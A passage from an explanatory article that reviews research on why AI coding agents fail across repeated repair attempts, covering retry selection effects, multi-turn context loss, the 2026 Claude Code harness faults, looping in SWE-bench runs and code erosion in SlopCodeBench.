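Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this on whole repositories in *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?*, using 75 real bugs from 12 Python projects. GPT-5.4 mini fixed the bug in 60% of first attempts, and the larger GPT-5.4 in 81%. After each failure, they restored the original files and gave the agent the original prompt again. These retries succeeded in 29.8% of cases for the smaller model and 43.5% for the larger one. Nothing carried over from the failed attempt, so the drop of about half is again due to selection.

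In another set of retries, the agent also received a shortened transcript of its failed attempt. These retries went somewhat better than the plain ones, at 39.2% and 54.1%, although the differences were within the range of chance. This suggests that a record of failure doesn't do serious harm. But Ye and colleagues tested only a single retry after a short attempt of at most eight responses, and the agent didn't have to work on top of its own failed edits. A session with a dozen failed fixes still in the code may go differently.

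Jain and Vedam tried the reverse, clearing the conversation but keeping the edits. They used GPT-5.6 Luna on four issues from SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, where the model often started making invalid tool calls. Whenever it made three in a row, they deleted the conversation and gave the model the issue again, with a short summary of which files had changed. None of the 20 attempts with this intervention succeeded, compared with 1 of 20 without it. The stale conversation doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle, but the model almost never solved these issues in either case, so a modest benefit could easily have gone unnoticed.

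Together, the experiments indicate that selection explains much of the falling curve, and they show that failed code can make small models perform worse. They offer little evidence that a strong model gets steadily worse over a few attempts. The best test would be a curve for current agents making many fix attempts in one continuous session on a real project, but nobody seems to have published one.

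### Which bugs are left over

Selection requires bugs to differ in difficulty, and they clearly do. In Ye and colleagues' experiment with the smaller model, whether a retry succeeded depended far more on which failure it was for than on the kind of retry. Each of 181 failures was retried five times, once with a plain retry and four times with different kinds of information about the failure. No retry succeeded for 63 of the failures, and all five succeeded for 17.

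Current models show a similar split. *CWE-bench* (2026) gave agents four attempts at each of 250 tasks that involved repairing security weaknesses in repositories. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all four attempts on 138 tasks, in none on 68, and in some but not all on the other 44. Astra failed at most three of the four attempts on each of those 44 tasks, so on average at least two thirds of its first-attempt failures were on tasks it never solved. Retrying those unsolved tasks in the same way wasted money. Claude Opus 5.5 was less consistent, with 132 tasks always solved, 52 never solved and 66 sometimes solved, so it gained more from retries.

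Some bugs are easier to fix partly because their error messages are more informative. Arimbur found that models eventually repaired about 77% of name errors on HumanEval, where the program uses a name that doesn't exist and the message includes that name. They repaired about 66% of syntax errors, where the code isn't valid Python. They repaired only about 45% of assertion errors, where the program runs but gives a wrong answer and the message gives little indication of where the reasoning went wrong. The bugs left after a round or two are therefore likely to be mostly mistakes in logic.

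Bugs that need only a small fix can also be hard for agents. *Beyond Resolution Rates* examined twelve tasks that no agent solved, although human annotators had rated them easy and the correct fix changed at most about ten lines in one file. The agents usually found the right file and wrote a plausible fix, but in ten of the twelve tasks they put it in the wrong layer of the program, where it treated a symptom but not the cause.

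The chance of fixing a bug can change, however. New information can make a hard bug easy, as a look at the checkout page would have done in Anna's shop, but a plain retry can do this only by luck.

*ExecCritic* (2026) gives an idea of how much good information can help a recent model. GPT-5.6 solved 81.5% of SWE-bench Verified without test feedback. With results from the benchmark's own tests, which normally stay hidden, it reached 89.7%, repairing about 44% of its failures. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, it rose from 61.6% to 73.4%, repairing about 31% of its failures. Some of this gain would probably have come from the extra attempts alone, and users rarely have a ready-made test that shows exactly when their bug is gone.

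## What does a long conversation do to the model's work?

A long debugging session fills the context with more than failed patches. Because the harness resends the conversation with every call, a guess from the agent's first reply is still in the context at its thirtieth. If the agent decided early on that the payment company was at fault, all its later work follows text that states this as fact. Outdated output also accumulates, such as a copy of a file from five edits ago or error messages from a version of the program that no longer exists. Thousands of lines of logs may surround the one line that matters, such as the user's remark that the fault appears only after a click on a certain panel.

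Researchers can partly separate these effects by keeping a task the same and changing only the conversation around it.

### The same task in one message or several

Laban and Hayashi (2025) ran the best-known experiment of this kind in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They took 600 instructions from existing benchmarks, including requests for Python functions, database queries and answers to school maths problems, and split each one into pieces. One problem asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks only how long before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, then gives the rate, the target and the melting in separate messages. GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one piece per message until the tested model gave a correct answer or the pieces ran out.

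Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, scores were on average 39% lower when the task arrived in pieces over several messages than when it was given whole. Models that received all the pieces in a single message kept 95% of their original score, so splitting the task lost little information.

Laban and Hayashi ran every task ten times with each model in each format, scored every run from 0 to 100, and defined two measures:

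- Aptitude is the 90th percentile of the scores, or roughly how well the model does in its best runs.
- Unreliability is the 90th percentile minus the 10th, or the gap between the best runs and the worst.

Splitting the task lowered aptitude by 16% on average and raised unreliability by 112%. Laban and Hayashi conclude that the models mainly become less reliable, and only slightly less able. That contrast is partly due to how aptitude and unreliability are measured. Four of the six kinds of task allow only two scores, 100 for a pass and 0 for a fail. If a model solves such a task in all ten runs when it gets the whole instruction, but in only five of ten when it gets the pieces, its aptitude stays at 100 and its unreliability rises from 0 to 100. The drop from ten successes to five is counted entirely as unreliability.

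The transcripts suggest how the models went wrong. They often gave a complete answer before they had all the information, guessed at what was missing, and then relied on that answer when new information arrived. They gave too much weight to the first and last messages and neglected the ones in between. They also wrote long replies full of assumptions, which they may later have confused with the user's requirements. The two reasoning models in the test, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others, and their replies were about a third longer.

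Bug reports often arrive in pieces as well. Zimin's precise description, for example, came only after the agent had already made several guesses.

The number of messages hardly mattered. Laban and Hayashi divided 31 of the tasks into two to eight pieces and gave them to GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and two pieces were enough to cause the problem. The experiment therefore shows that even a short conversation can go wrong, but it provides little evidence about very long ones.

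They also tried repeating the user's information, on the four pass-or-fail tasks. These are the percentages solved:

| How the model received the task | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original instruction in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All the pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per message | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per message, each message repeating the earlier pieces | 61.8 | 65.3 |
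| One piece per message, then all of them again in a last message | 66.5 | 76.6 |

The second and last rows are the most useful comparison. In both, the model eventually gets a message containing the entire task. The main difference is that in the last row this message comes after a conversation, and in that setting GPT-4o-mini solved 18 percentage points fewer tasks and GPT-4o solved 14 fewer. This is good evidence that the earlier conversation itself hurts performance, even when the user's final request is complete.

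Scores fell less on coding than on some other tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 78.0% to 65.6% on Python functions, but from 93.9% to 34.9% on database queries. A coding agent can also run its program and see an error, which the models in this experiment couldn't do. But the simulated conversations always supplied everything the model needed by the end. Real ones often don't, so Laban and Hayashi expect them to go worse.

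### Misleading history or unclear users?

In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that models get lost because of a gap between what users mean and what models infer. Training rewards models for giving helpful answers instead of asking repeated questions, so when a request is vague, a model assumes whatever an average user would most likely want. If the user then adds a detail without objecting to the answer, the model may take this as approval. On this account, the model could do what the user intended but is working on a different task, and a larger model would only be better at guessing what the average user wants.

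One remedy is a separate model call, the Mediator, which reads the conversation and rewrites it as one complete request. The working model then answers that request without seeing the conversation. The Mediator follows a short list of rules. Another model call derives these rules by comparing failed conversations with complete instructions for the same tasks.

Liu and colleagues tested this on four of Laban and Hayashi's tasks, with the pieces in a more logical order. GPT-5.2 solved over 90% of problems when it got the whole instructions at once, 48.5% when it got them in pieces, and 72.6% when it got them in pieces with the Mediator. For GPT-4o-mini, the Mediator raised the score from 53.6% to 73.9%, while an ordinary summary of the conversation raised it to only 54.7%.

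The Mediator works, but its success doesn't show what causes the problem. One of its example rules is to collect facts only from the user's messages and ignore the AI's replies. It therefore both clarifies the request and removes the model's own wrong answers, and either change could produce the gain. Liu and colleagues also argue that the conversation lacks information the model needs. That may be true with many real users, but in this benchmark the user has supplied all of it by the end.

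Better training alone seems able to close the gap, although Liu and colleagues claim it can't. *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes a way for models to train themselves to handle split-up maths problems. The method recovered 75–100% of the performance they had lost, and the improvement carried over to other kinds of task with little extra training. In Laban and Hayashi's data, models kept roughly 60% of their performance, but Liu and colleagues support their claim by citing a constant loss of about 60% across models.

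Another explanation, from Setti, Rachapudi and colleagues (2026) in *SeDT*, is that the model receives a conversation as a flat list with nothing to mark which messages matter. They scored each of the user's messages for relevance and included the scores in the final prompt. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B all did better than with the plain conversation on all three tasks tested. But the final prompt also put the user's messages in one place, which may have helped as much as the scores.

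### Do the models of 2026 still get lost?

Newer models still lose accuracy in long conversations, though less than before. In February 2026, Laban's team repeated the experiment with models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the average loss had shrunk from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10–20% on Python tasks. However, coding results vary a lot. In Liu and colleagues' test, GPT-5.2's score on Python functions fell from 83.2% to 39.4%, a loss of more than half.

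*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in September. When instructions came in pieces instead of whole, scores fell by 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 16.4 for Grok 4.5, compared with 19.3 for the older GPT-4o. Grok 4.5 had the highest score of the five models on whole instructions but not the smallest loss, so a strong result on an ordinary benchmark doesn't guarantee that a model will handle a conversation well. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation* (2026) tested models that search documents for their answers. Most still lost accuracy over several turns, but at least one kept nearly all of its single-message performance, so some models may have almost solved the problem.

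In these experiments, the user reveals a task that was fixed from the start, but vibe coders usually keep asking for changes. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) gave six models 542 programming tasks whose requirements grew over eight turns. In 40–73% of the tasks, depending on the model, the code stopped doing something it had done correctly earlier, and later turns rarely fixed it. Requests to handle errors or accept a wider range of inputs caused many of these regressions. Some of them may have occurred because each new requirement made the task harder.

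### Is it the content or the length?

"Context rot" is a popular name for the idea that a model's work gets worse as the amount of text in its context grows, even if none of that text is wrong. Setti and colleagues cite earlier work in which models relied mostly on the beginning and end of a long input and neglected the middle. If that applies to debugging sessions, a model may neglect a detail just because the user mentioned it halfway through. But a longer conversation usually also contains more wrong guesses, so an experiment has to separate the effect of length from the effect of those guesses.

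Li and colleagues did this by editing finished conversations. They kept all the user's messages, replaced each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its last answer again. In a second version, they repeated the word to match the original reply's length. On the 264 conversations where they compared the versions, the short replacements raised the average score by 6.9 points and the long ones by 6.8, so removing the content of the replies helped and the length of the conversation made almost no difference.

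This rules out length as the main cause only for short conversations like these. Li and colleagues capped each reply at 1,000 tokens, whereas a coding session can contain hundreds of times as much text. They also matched word counts, which doesn't match token counts exactly. A repeated word may also be easier to ignore than a real log file.

Much longer conversations seem to hurt weaker models. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested assistants that had to use evidence, including images, from earlier in a conversation. As the conversations grew, performance fell by 43% for the open model Qwen3-VL-30B and by 98% for the smaller Qwen3-VL-4B. GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed stable, perhaps partly because they often used a tool to look up earlier material. A coding agent can do something similar by reopening a file instead of relying on an old copy in its context.

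Replacing the model's own replies helped in some conversations and hurt in others. The gains and losses nearly cancelled out, so the average score across all 2,973 conversations rose by only 2.7 points. On the pass-or-fail tasks, replacing the replies turned 50.9% of failures into successes, but also 14.7% of successes into failures. Some of these results would have changed on any second run, so Li and colleagues reran 40 conversations with a small model, Qwen3-14B. The edited versions scored about 36 points higher than reruns with the history unchanged. The researchers had chosen conversations that had gone badly, so the typical benefit is much smaller.

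For Python functions, the change lowered the average score by 13.3 points, probably because the earlier replies contained partly correct code that the model could build on. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that a transcript of one failed attempt did not seriously harm repair agents.

Li and colleagues then replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 63.7% of the conversations, at least one of these replacements improved the result. But most replacements changed nothing, and about one in ten made the result worse. How close a reply was to the end of the conversation had almost no bearing on whether replacing it helped.

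### When Claude Code lost its reasoning

In spring 2026, many Claude Code users had the opposite problem without knowing it. The harness was deleting history that the model needed. In April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced weeks of complaints to three faults in the harness:

| Change | In effect | Models affected | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Default reasoning effort went from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Users found the agent less intelligent |
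| Resumed sessions lost older reasoning at every turn | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | The agent seemed "forgetful and repetitive" |
| A new instruction limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to about 100 | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | One evaluation fell by 3% for both Opus models |

The second fault is the most relevant to debugging loops. Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation, so the model can see at each step why it made its earlier edits. Anthropic meant to clear older reasoning only once, to make resuming the conversation cheaper and faster, but because of the bug, every later request included only the latest block of reasoning. If the user sent a message during a task, the agent lost its reasoning about that task too.

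The edits, commands and output remained in the conversation, so the agent could see what it had done, but often not why. The agent in Anna's shop had much the same problem on Tuesday, when it undid Monday's fix.

The bug appeared only after an hour's pause, but pauses that long are common in some people's work. Willison had 11 idle sessions open when Anthropic published its explanation, and he estimates that he writes more prompts in such sessions than in recently started ones. Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions the bug affected or how much more often it made the agent repeat itself.

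### What users noticed, and why the tests didn't

Users had been complaining for weeks by then. The most detailed complaint came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, who published an analysis of her team's logs on GitHub. It covered 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*. Its main finding, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, was that between late February and early March Claude went from reading several files before making a change to editing much sooner. It also made more mistakes and needed more help. Laurenzo concluded that Claude "cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering". Claude generated the published report, according to PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'*.

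Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, disputed part of the analysis on the forum Hacker News. He wrote that a display change had hidden the model's reasoning from users and from the saved logs, so the model could appear from the logs to be reasoning less when it wasn't. He also named two changes that did affect reasoning: a setting from 9 February that let the model decide how long to think, and the lower default effort in March. A commenter who claimed to have written the analysis replied that the decline persisted with effort at maximum and the February setting turned off.

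The decline Laurenzo describes began in February, before any of Anthropic's three faults and a month before the bug that deleted reasoning. Her logs may show a real change, but they can't be evidence for that bug, although InfoQ considers her symptoms a close match for the three faults. A complaint from Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, fits the bug better. In mid-April, Nolan quoted him as saying that, even at maximum effort, Claude Code "ignores instructions, and repeats mistakes". The lower default effort can't explain that, but he doesn't say in the post whether he was resuming idle sessions.

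Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first it couldn't tell the complaints apart from the usual variation in feedback. The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. A test that runs a new session without stopping can't trigger a bug that appears only after an hour's pause. An unrelated internal experiment and an unrelated change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning also made the bug harder to find. The display change suppressed it in most command-line sessions. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

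Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty code change. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could also see the related code repositories, but Opus 4.6 didn't.

An agent may repeat a failed fix because a wrong guess is still in its context and it keeps building on that guess, or because its earlier reasoning is missing and it can't see why it abandoned the fix. A user who sees the same fix fail for the third time can't easily tell which is happening. Deleting history can cure the first problem and cause the second. A simple rule such as keeping only the latest messages won't reliably separate harmful history from useful history either, since the harmful replies in Li and colleagues' conversations could be almost anywhere.

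## Do agents working alone still go in circles?

On a benchmark such as SWE-bench Verified, no user corrects the agent or asks for another attempt, so any going in circles comes from the agent itself. In 2024, agents often edited the same piece of code over and over without getting it to run. Newer agents seldom do this, and more often submit a plausible but wrong change.

### The cycle of edits and errors

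*Beyond Resolution Rates*, which covers 19 agents, includes a clear example of the old pattern. A function in the web framework Django was dropping digits from decimal numbers, and the correct fix changed one line. GPT-4, running in a harness called SWE-agent, found the right file but then made repeated edits, with 28 syntax errors in 36 actions. It never ran the project's tests. Claude Sonnet 4 took 37 actions in the same harness. It read the code, reproduced the bug, made a single edit and checked it several times before submitting.

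In 2024, 23.4% of GPT-4's failed runs in SWE-agent got stuck in a cycle like this. In *RepoLaunch*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) put the share for newer models at under 4%. They tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5, on recent issues from projects in languages such as Java and Rust.

The comparison is good evidence of a large drop, but not of its exact size. Nobody reran GPT-4 on the new tasks, and the two figures come from different lists of failure types and different labelling models. Li and colleagues labelled the runs with GPT-5.2 and say its proportions were within 20% of those from manual labelling, but not whether they mean percentage points. If they mean percentage points, the possible error is several times larger than the 4% figure. But GPT-4 also failed more often, so the gap is at least as wide when measured as a share of all runs, at about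 19% for GPT-4 and under 3% for the newer models.

The drop is also limited to one kind of loop. GPT-4's trouble usually began with a syntax error, such as wrong indentation, which it then failed to correct. That is a different problem from writing valid code but repeatedly acting on a wrong diagnosis. Agents have become better at editing, but these figures don't show whether they have also become better at abandoning a wrong diagnosis.

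In *What Resolve Rate Hides*, Shu, Chong and colleagues (2026) used fixed rules, rather than a model's judgement, to look for loops. They collected 2,500 runs on SWE-bench Verified with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5. One rule detects when an agent goes through a cycle of reading, editing and rereading a file at least twice, and each edit either fails or is overwritten by a later one. This happened in 8.8% of failed runs and 5.0% of successful ones, so it was uncommon and often harmless. On the Python tasks of the harder SWE-bench Pro, it was somewhat more common in successful runs than in failed ones.

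Much more often, the agent read or searched at least ten times in a row without editing or testing anything. This happened in 56.1% of failed runs and 41.1% of successful ones. Shu and colleagues call it a search loop, but their definition also covers an agent that opens ten different files for good reasons. It occurred in 34.2% of runs on easy tasks and 67.6% on hard ones, so its link with failure may largely reflect task difficulty. In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, the agents that read for longer before their first edit tended to solve more tasks.

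### What goes wrong instead

Only 5.41% of the failed runs in *RepoLaunch* reached the limit of 100 steps. In most of the others, the agent stopped on its own with a change that didn't pass the tests. A major reason was that the agent hadn't looked at all the files that needed changing, or had edited the wrong lines. Agents also often failed to reproduce the bug or check their fix, mostly because they didn't know how to run the project. In 5.90% of failures, the change broke something that had worked before.

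On Windows, agents had trouble running the project and reproducing the bug considerably more often, but they wrote faulty implementations less often. Many of the fixes were simple, such as changing the format of a file path. The agents had more difficulty setting up and running the program.

The labels for wrong locations should be treated with some caution, because they compare the agent's change with the project's own fix, and a bug can have more than one good fix. In *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour*, Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues (2025) made the same comparison for successful runs, using three agents on two sets of SWE-bench tasks. Only 21–34% of the successful changes touched all the functions in the project's fix, so missing some of them is normal even when the repair works. The choice of file is more informative. Of the successful changes, 92–97% included all the files in the project's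 fix, compared with 59–81% of the failed ones, so most failed runs still found the right files.

Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-EVO*, tested agents on larger jobs. Each of their 48 tasks gives the agent the release notes for the next version of a Python project and asks for all the changes in them, which affect 21 files on average. GPT-5 mini read the failed runs from the SWE-agent harness and chose one main cause for each:

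| Model | How its runs typically failed |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | Misread or ignored the instructions (over 60% of failures) |
| GPT-5 mini and nano | More faulty code, tool errors and syntax errors than GPT-5 |
| o3, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o | More loops and early stops than GPT-5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Often loops, or failures in running things |
| Kimi K2, Qwen3-Coder, gpt-oss-120b | Mainly faulty code |
| GLM-4.5 | No dominant cause |

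A loop here means any repeated reading, editing or testing without real progress, not only the cycle of edits and errors. The table suggests that as OpenAI's models improved, they looped less and more often did the wrong job. Tang and colleagues saw a similar shift in users' complaints, from faulty code towards failures to follow instructions.

But these labels are weaker evidence than a count. Le and colleagues haven't checked them against human judgement, and GPT-5 had only 38 failed runs to label. The judge also had to choose the most fundamental cause, so if an agent misread a requirement and then went in circles, the run would probably count as a misreading. The agents' instructions average about 2,400 words, so there is far more to misread than in a typical bug report.

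In one of Majgaonkar and colleagues' case studies, two agents got stuck without repeating themselves. The mathematics library SymPy was giving a wrong answer when dividing polynomials. The agents, OpenHands and Prometheus, reproduced the error but wrongly blamed the way one function handled symbols. Their changes caused new errors, which they tried to fix with more code, and neither reconsidered its diagnosis. A third agent, SWE-agent, suspected the division itself and solved the issue. Each new error gave the failed agents something different to work on, so their runs could look like progress from one step to the next. This is the chain of regressions that users describe, but it happened without a user involved. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the case comes from a small sample, so it doesn't show how common such chains are now.

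### Why failed runs look longer

If agents get stuck, their failed runs should be longer than their successful ones. Majgaonkar and colleagues expected this and found it in all three agents they studied, with failed runs 12.6% to 82.5% longer on average. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, OpenHands averaged 54 steps in successful runs and 99 in failed ones. The researchers suggest that stopping long runs early could reduce wasted computation.

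*Beyond Resolution Rates* gives reason for doubt. Across all tasks, failed runs were 14% to 112% longer than successful ones, depending on the agent, but the result reverses when the task is held constant. On the tasks that only some agents solved, successful runs averaged 44.0 steps and failed ones 39.6.

Both results can be true at once, as an invented example shows. A careful agent and a hasty one each try three bugs:

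| Bug | Careful agent | Hasty agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | Solved in 30 steps | Solved in 20 steps |
| Medium | Solved in 50 steps | Failed after 40 steps |
| Hard | Failed after 70 steps | Failed after 60 steps |

The careful agent averages 40 steps when it succeeds and 70 when it fails, and the hasty agent averages 20 and 50. Yet on the medium bug, the only one where the outcomes differ, the successful run is longer. Neither agent in the example is going in circles, but the difficulty of the bugs is enough to make failed runs longer on average.

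The real data fit this explanation, since all 19 agents took more steps on harder tasks. But the same-task comparison also has a weakness, because it compares different agents. The ones that succeed may be stronger models that also happen to work in smaller steps, so the extra steps may not be why they succeed. To test whether long runs are a bad sign for a given agent and bug, you would have to run that agent on that bug many times, and *Beyond Resolution Rates* has only one run per agent and task.

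The length of a run is therefore a poor way to tell whether an agent is stuck. Two runs on a bug in the astronomy library Astropy both took 32 steps. GPT-4 edited the code in its first step, got an error, and kept patching and getting errors until the end. Kimi K2, in a harness called CodeSweep, read the code first. Several of its patches then failed too, but a later one passed its test and the agent solved the task. Halfway through, it might have been hard to tell the two runs apart by their repeated failures.

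The clearest difference was in the first ten steps, where agents that spent more of their steps editing solved fewer tasks (a correlation of −0.78 across 19 agents). This doesn't prove that making an agent read first would help, because the weakest models were also among the quickest to edit. Each agent also behaved much the same way on small and large bugs, so early editing seems to depend more on the agent than on the task.

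### Five attempts, one blind spot

A wrong fix ends a benchmark run, but in a vibe-coding session the user reports that the bug is still there and the agent tries again. The session can therefore become a loop even if the agent never goes in circles within a single attempt, because each attempt can end in the same mistake.

An agent can go in circles even when its attempts share no history. In *SWE-Trail*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had the model GLM-5.1 attempt each of 300 issues five times, starting fresh every time. On average, two failed attempts at the same issue had 84% of their changed files in common. For 93 of the 198 issues where they could calculate this overlap, all the failed attempts changed exactly the same files. The attempts may all have found the right file, so the overlap alone doesn't show that they shared a mistake.

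One example of this mistake comes from an issue in schemars, a library for the programming language Rust. The library contains a list of keywords that determines which settings it passes to another part of the program. In all five attempts, the agent made the same one-line change to this list, went back to reading the code without testing the change, and failed to fix the issue.

Li and colleagues then collected five new runs with a system that uses the earlier attempts but never shows them to the agent. It works like this:

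1. Before the new runs, the system looks for a recurring pattern in the failed attempts and turns it into a rule. Here, the rule applies if the agent has edited something, hasn't checked it since, and has spent at least three of its last ten actions reading or searching.
2. When a new run matches the rule, the agent proposes eight possible next actions.
3. The system picks two of them and tries each briefly on its own copy of the project. In the run that the paper describes, one was to continue reading, and the other was to run two sets of tests.
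4. The system keeps the copy with the better evidence, and the agent carries on from there.

In this run, the system chose the tests, and the agent went on to solve the issue. Four of the five new runs succeeded. The model itself had suggested the test, so the agent had been able to propose one all along, but it hadn't chosen to run one after the edit in any of the first five attempts.

It is less clear how the tests helped. They all passed, so the agent can't have learned from them what was wrong with its change. Running them may have led it to examine the change more closely, but the published account doesn't describe what it did next and covers only one of the four successful runs.

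The average benefit was much smaller than in this case. The first five attempts had left 212 of the 300 issues unsolved. Five more ordinary attempts solved at least 11 of these, and five guided ones at least 16, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The system is mainly meant to collect training data for other models rather than to rescue failed repairs. Still, both methods left most of the 212 issues unsolved, which suggests that a missing test was rarely the only obstacle.

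The schemars case shows that separate attempts can make the same mistake. Clearing the conversation removes the agent's earlier wrong guess, but the same model may make that guess again from the same code. If five new sessions all produce the same fix, their agreement is therefore weak evidence that the fix is right.

Which tasks an agent fails on also seems to depend more on the model than on the harness. In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, two agents that used Claude Opus 4.5 in different harnesses each solved about 79% of the tasks. They had the same outcome on 93% of tasks, compared with the roughly two thirds expected if their successes had been unrelated, so they mostly failed on the same ones. Agents that shared a harness but used different models had the same outcome on only 47–88% of tasks, partly because some of the models were much weaker than others. Failures also coincide because some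 tasks are hard for every model. But for a user who keeps getting the same wrong fix, switching to another harness with the same model seems unlikely to change much.

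## Does the trouble grow with the codebase?

On SWE-bench Verified, an agent makes one change to code that people have written and maintained for years. In a vibe-coded project, the agent soon works mostly on its own earlier code, including any shortcuts it took. If that code gets harder to change as it grows, a new session won't help much, because it clears the conversation but leaves the files unchanged.

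### Agents extending their own programs

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, March 2026) tests this with 36 programming problems divided into 196 stages. The agent writes a program from scratch in the first stage of each problem, then extends it to meet new requirements in each later stage. A later revision of the benchmark covers 15 models in harnesses such as Claude Code and Codex.

In the first stage of one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches Python files for a piece of text. The second stage adds two more programming languages, the third adds searches by code structure, the fourth adds automatic corrections, and the fifth adds another three languages. An agent that spreads Python-specific logic through the whole program in the first stage, instead of keeping it in one replaceable part, has to rewrite much of it in the second and fifth.

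The requirements describe only what the program should do, so the agent decides how to organise the code. The agent never sees the tests or learns whether it passed. Each stage begins with a new conversation, and only the project's files carry over.

GPT 5.5 had the best result, fully passing 29 of 196 stages (14.8%). No model got through every stage of any problem. To pass a stage fully, the program must pass all the tests for that stage and for every earlier one. GPT 5.5's score rises to 28.1% if only the stage's own tests count, and to 66.8% if only the core tests count. The core tests cover what the requirements state or show outright, so the agents usually got the main behaviour right and missed details.

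A falling rate of full passes wouldn't prove much, because a detail missed in the second stage also fails every later stage unless the agent corrects it. Suppose an agent meets each stage's new requirements 80% of the time and never repairs an old mistake. It would pass only 33% of fifth stages (0.8⁵), even though its work never got worse.

But scores that leave out the earlier stages' tests fell too. The average score on core tests dropped from 64.6% at the first stage to 35.5% at the last. The share of stages that passed all of their own tests fell from roughly 26% to 7%, judging by the ratios Orlanski and colleagues give. The average cost per stage rose 2.2-fold.

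A long conversation can't explain this decline, because the agent started a new one at each stage and carried over only the project's files. The code in those files is an obvious possible cause, but the later stages may also be harder in themselves, since searching by code structure is harder than searching for text, whoever wrote the rest of the program. To separate the two causes, you would have to give agents the same late stage twice, once with their own code and once with a clean program. Orlanski and colleagues never swap in a clean program, because they want the agent to face the consequences of its early decisions.

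### How erosion is calculated

Orlanski and colleagues also measured the quality of the code. Their main measure is erosion, the degree to which a program's complexity is concentrated in a few complicated functions. It starts from cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent routes through a function. A function with no decisions in it has a complexity of 1, and each "if" or loop adds about 1. Each function then gets a mass:

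mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the mass of all functions with a complexity above 10, divided by the mass of all functions in the program.

Suppose a program has one large function with 100 lines and a complexity of 20, and ten small functions, each with 9 lines and a complexity of 3. The large function's mass is 20 × √100 = 200. Each small function's mass is 3 × √9 = 9, so the ten total 90. Only the large function is above the limit, so erosion is 200/290 = 0.69.

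Now the agent has to add a feature that takes ten more decisions and 44 more lines. If it patches them into the large function, that function's complexity rises to 30, its length to 144 lines and its mass to 30 × √144 = 360. Erosion rises to 360/450 = 0.80. If the agent instead writes five more small functions like the existing ones, they add 45 to the total mass, and erosion falls to 200/335 = 0.60.

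Agents usually did something closer to patching. Erosion rose in 77% of runs, and the average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7. In one eight-stage problem, Claude Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 lines to 240, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92. The function first used Python's standard tool for reading command-line options, but by the end the agent had replaced that tool with handwritten code for seven options, each with two nearly identical branches.

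This kind of code makes the next fix harder in two ways. In a long function, many branches share the same variables, so a change for one case can easily alter another, and the agent has to follow far more of the code to notice. In duplicated code, fixing one copy leaves the others unchanged. If the handwritten branches all mishandle an empty value, the agent has to correct all fourteen, and if it finds only the one in the bug report, the user will run into the same bug with a different option.

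Orlanski calls the agents "lazy patchers" because they copy code instead of reorganising it, but the habits differ between models. In a comparison of two models from early 2026, Orlanski found that Claude Opus 4.6 copied code and let it sprawl, while GPT-5.3 Codex built too many layers of abstraction. Both produced enormous functions that did nearly everything.

### Is messy code the reason for the failures?

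It seems natural that eroded code would lead to failed stages, but the benchmark's own data barely support this. Orlanski and colleagues calculated how well several properties of the code predict the pass rate and cost of the next stage. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one:

| Property of the code | Correlation with next pass rate | Correlation with next cost |
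| --- | --- | --- |
| Erosion | −0.02 | 0.17 |
| Share of duplicated lines | −0.04 | 0.11 |
| Complexity of the most complex function | −0.12 | 0.36 |
| Number of lines | −0.21 | 0.50 |

Erosion barely predicts whether the next stage will pass. The number of lines predicts it better, but still weakly. One reason may be that erosion is a proportion. A 50-line program consisting of a single complicated function scores 1.0, the maximum, yet an agent can read it quickly. Size is a better predictor of cost, probably because the agent has to reread the program in each new conversation. But programs also grow with every stage, so the number of lines may partly reflect how difficult the later stages are.

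Orlanski and colleagues also tried to make the code cleaner, which is a more direct test. They gave three models a prompt that listed habits to avoid, such as oversized functions, deep nesting and unnecessary checks. These are the results for erosion and for the percentage of stages fully passed:

| Model | Erosion, basic prompt | Erosion, quality prompt | Fully passed, basic prompt | Fully passed, quality prompt |
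| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 0.64 | 0.42 | 11.2% | 11.2% |
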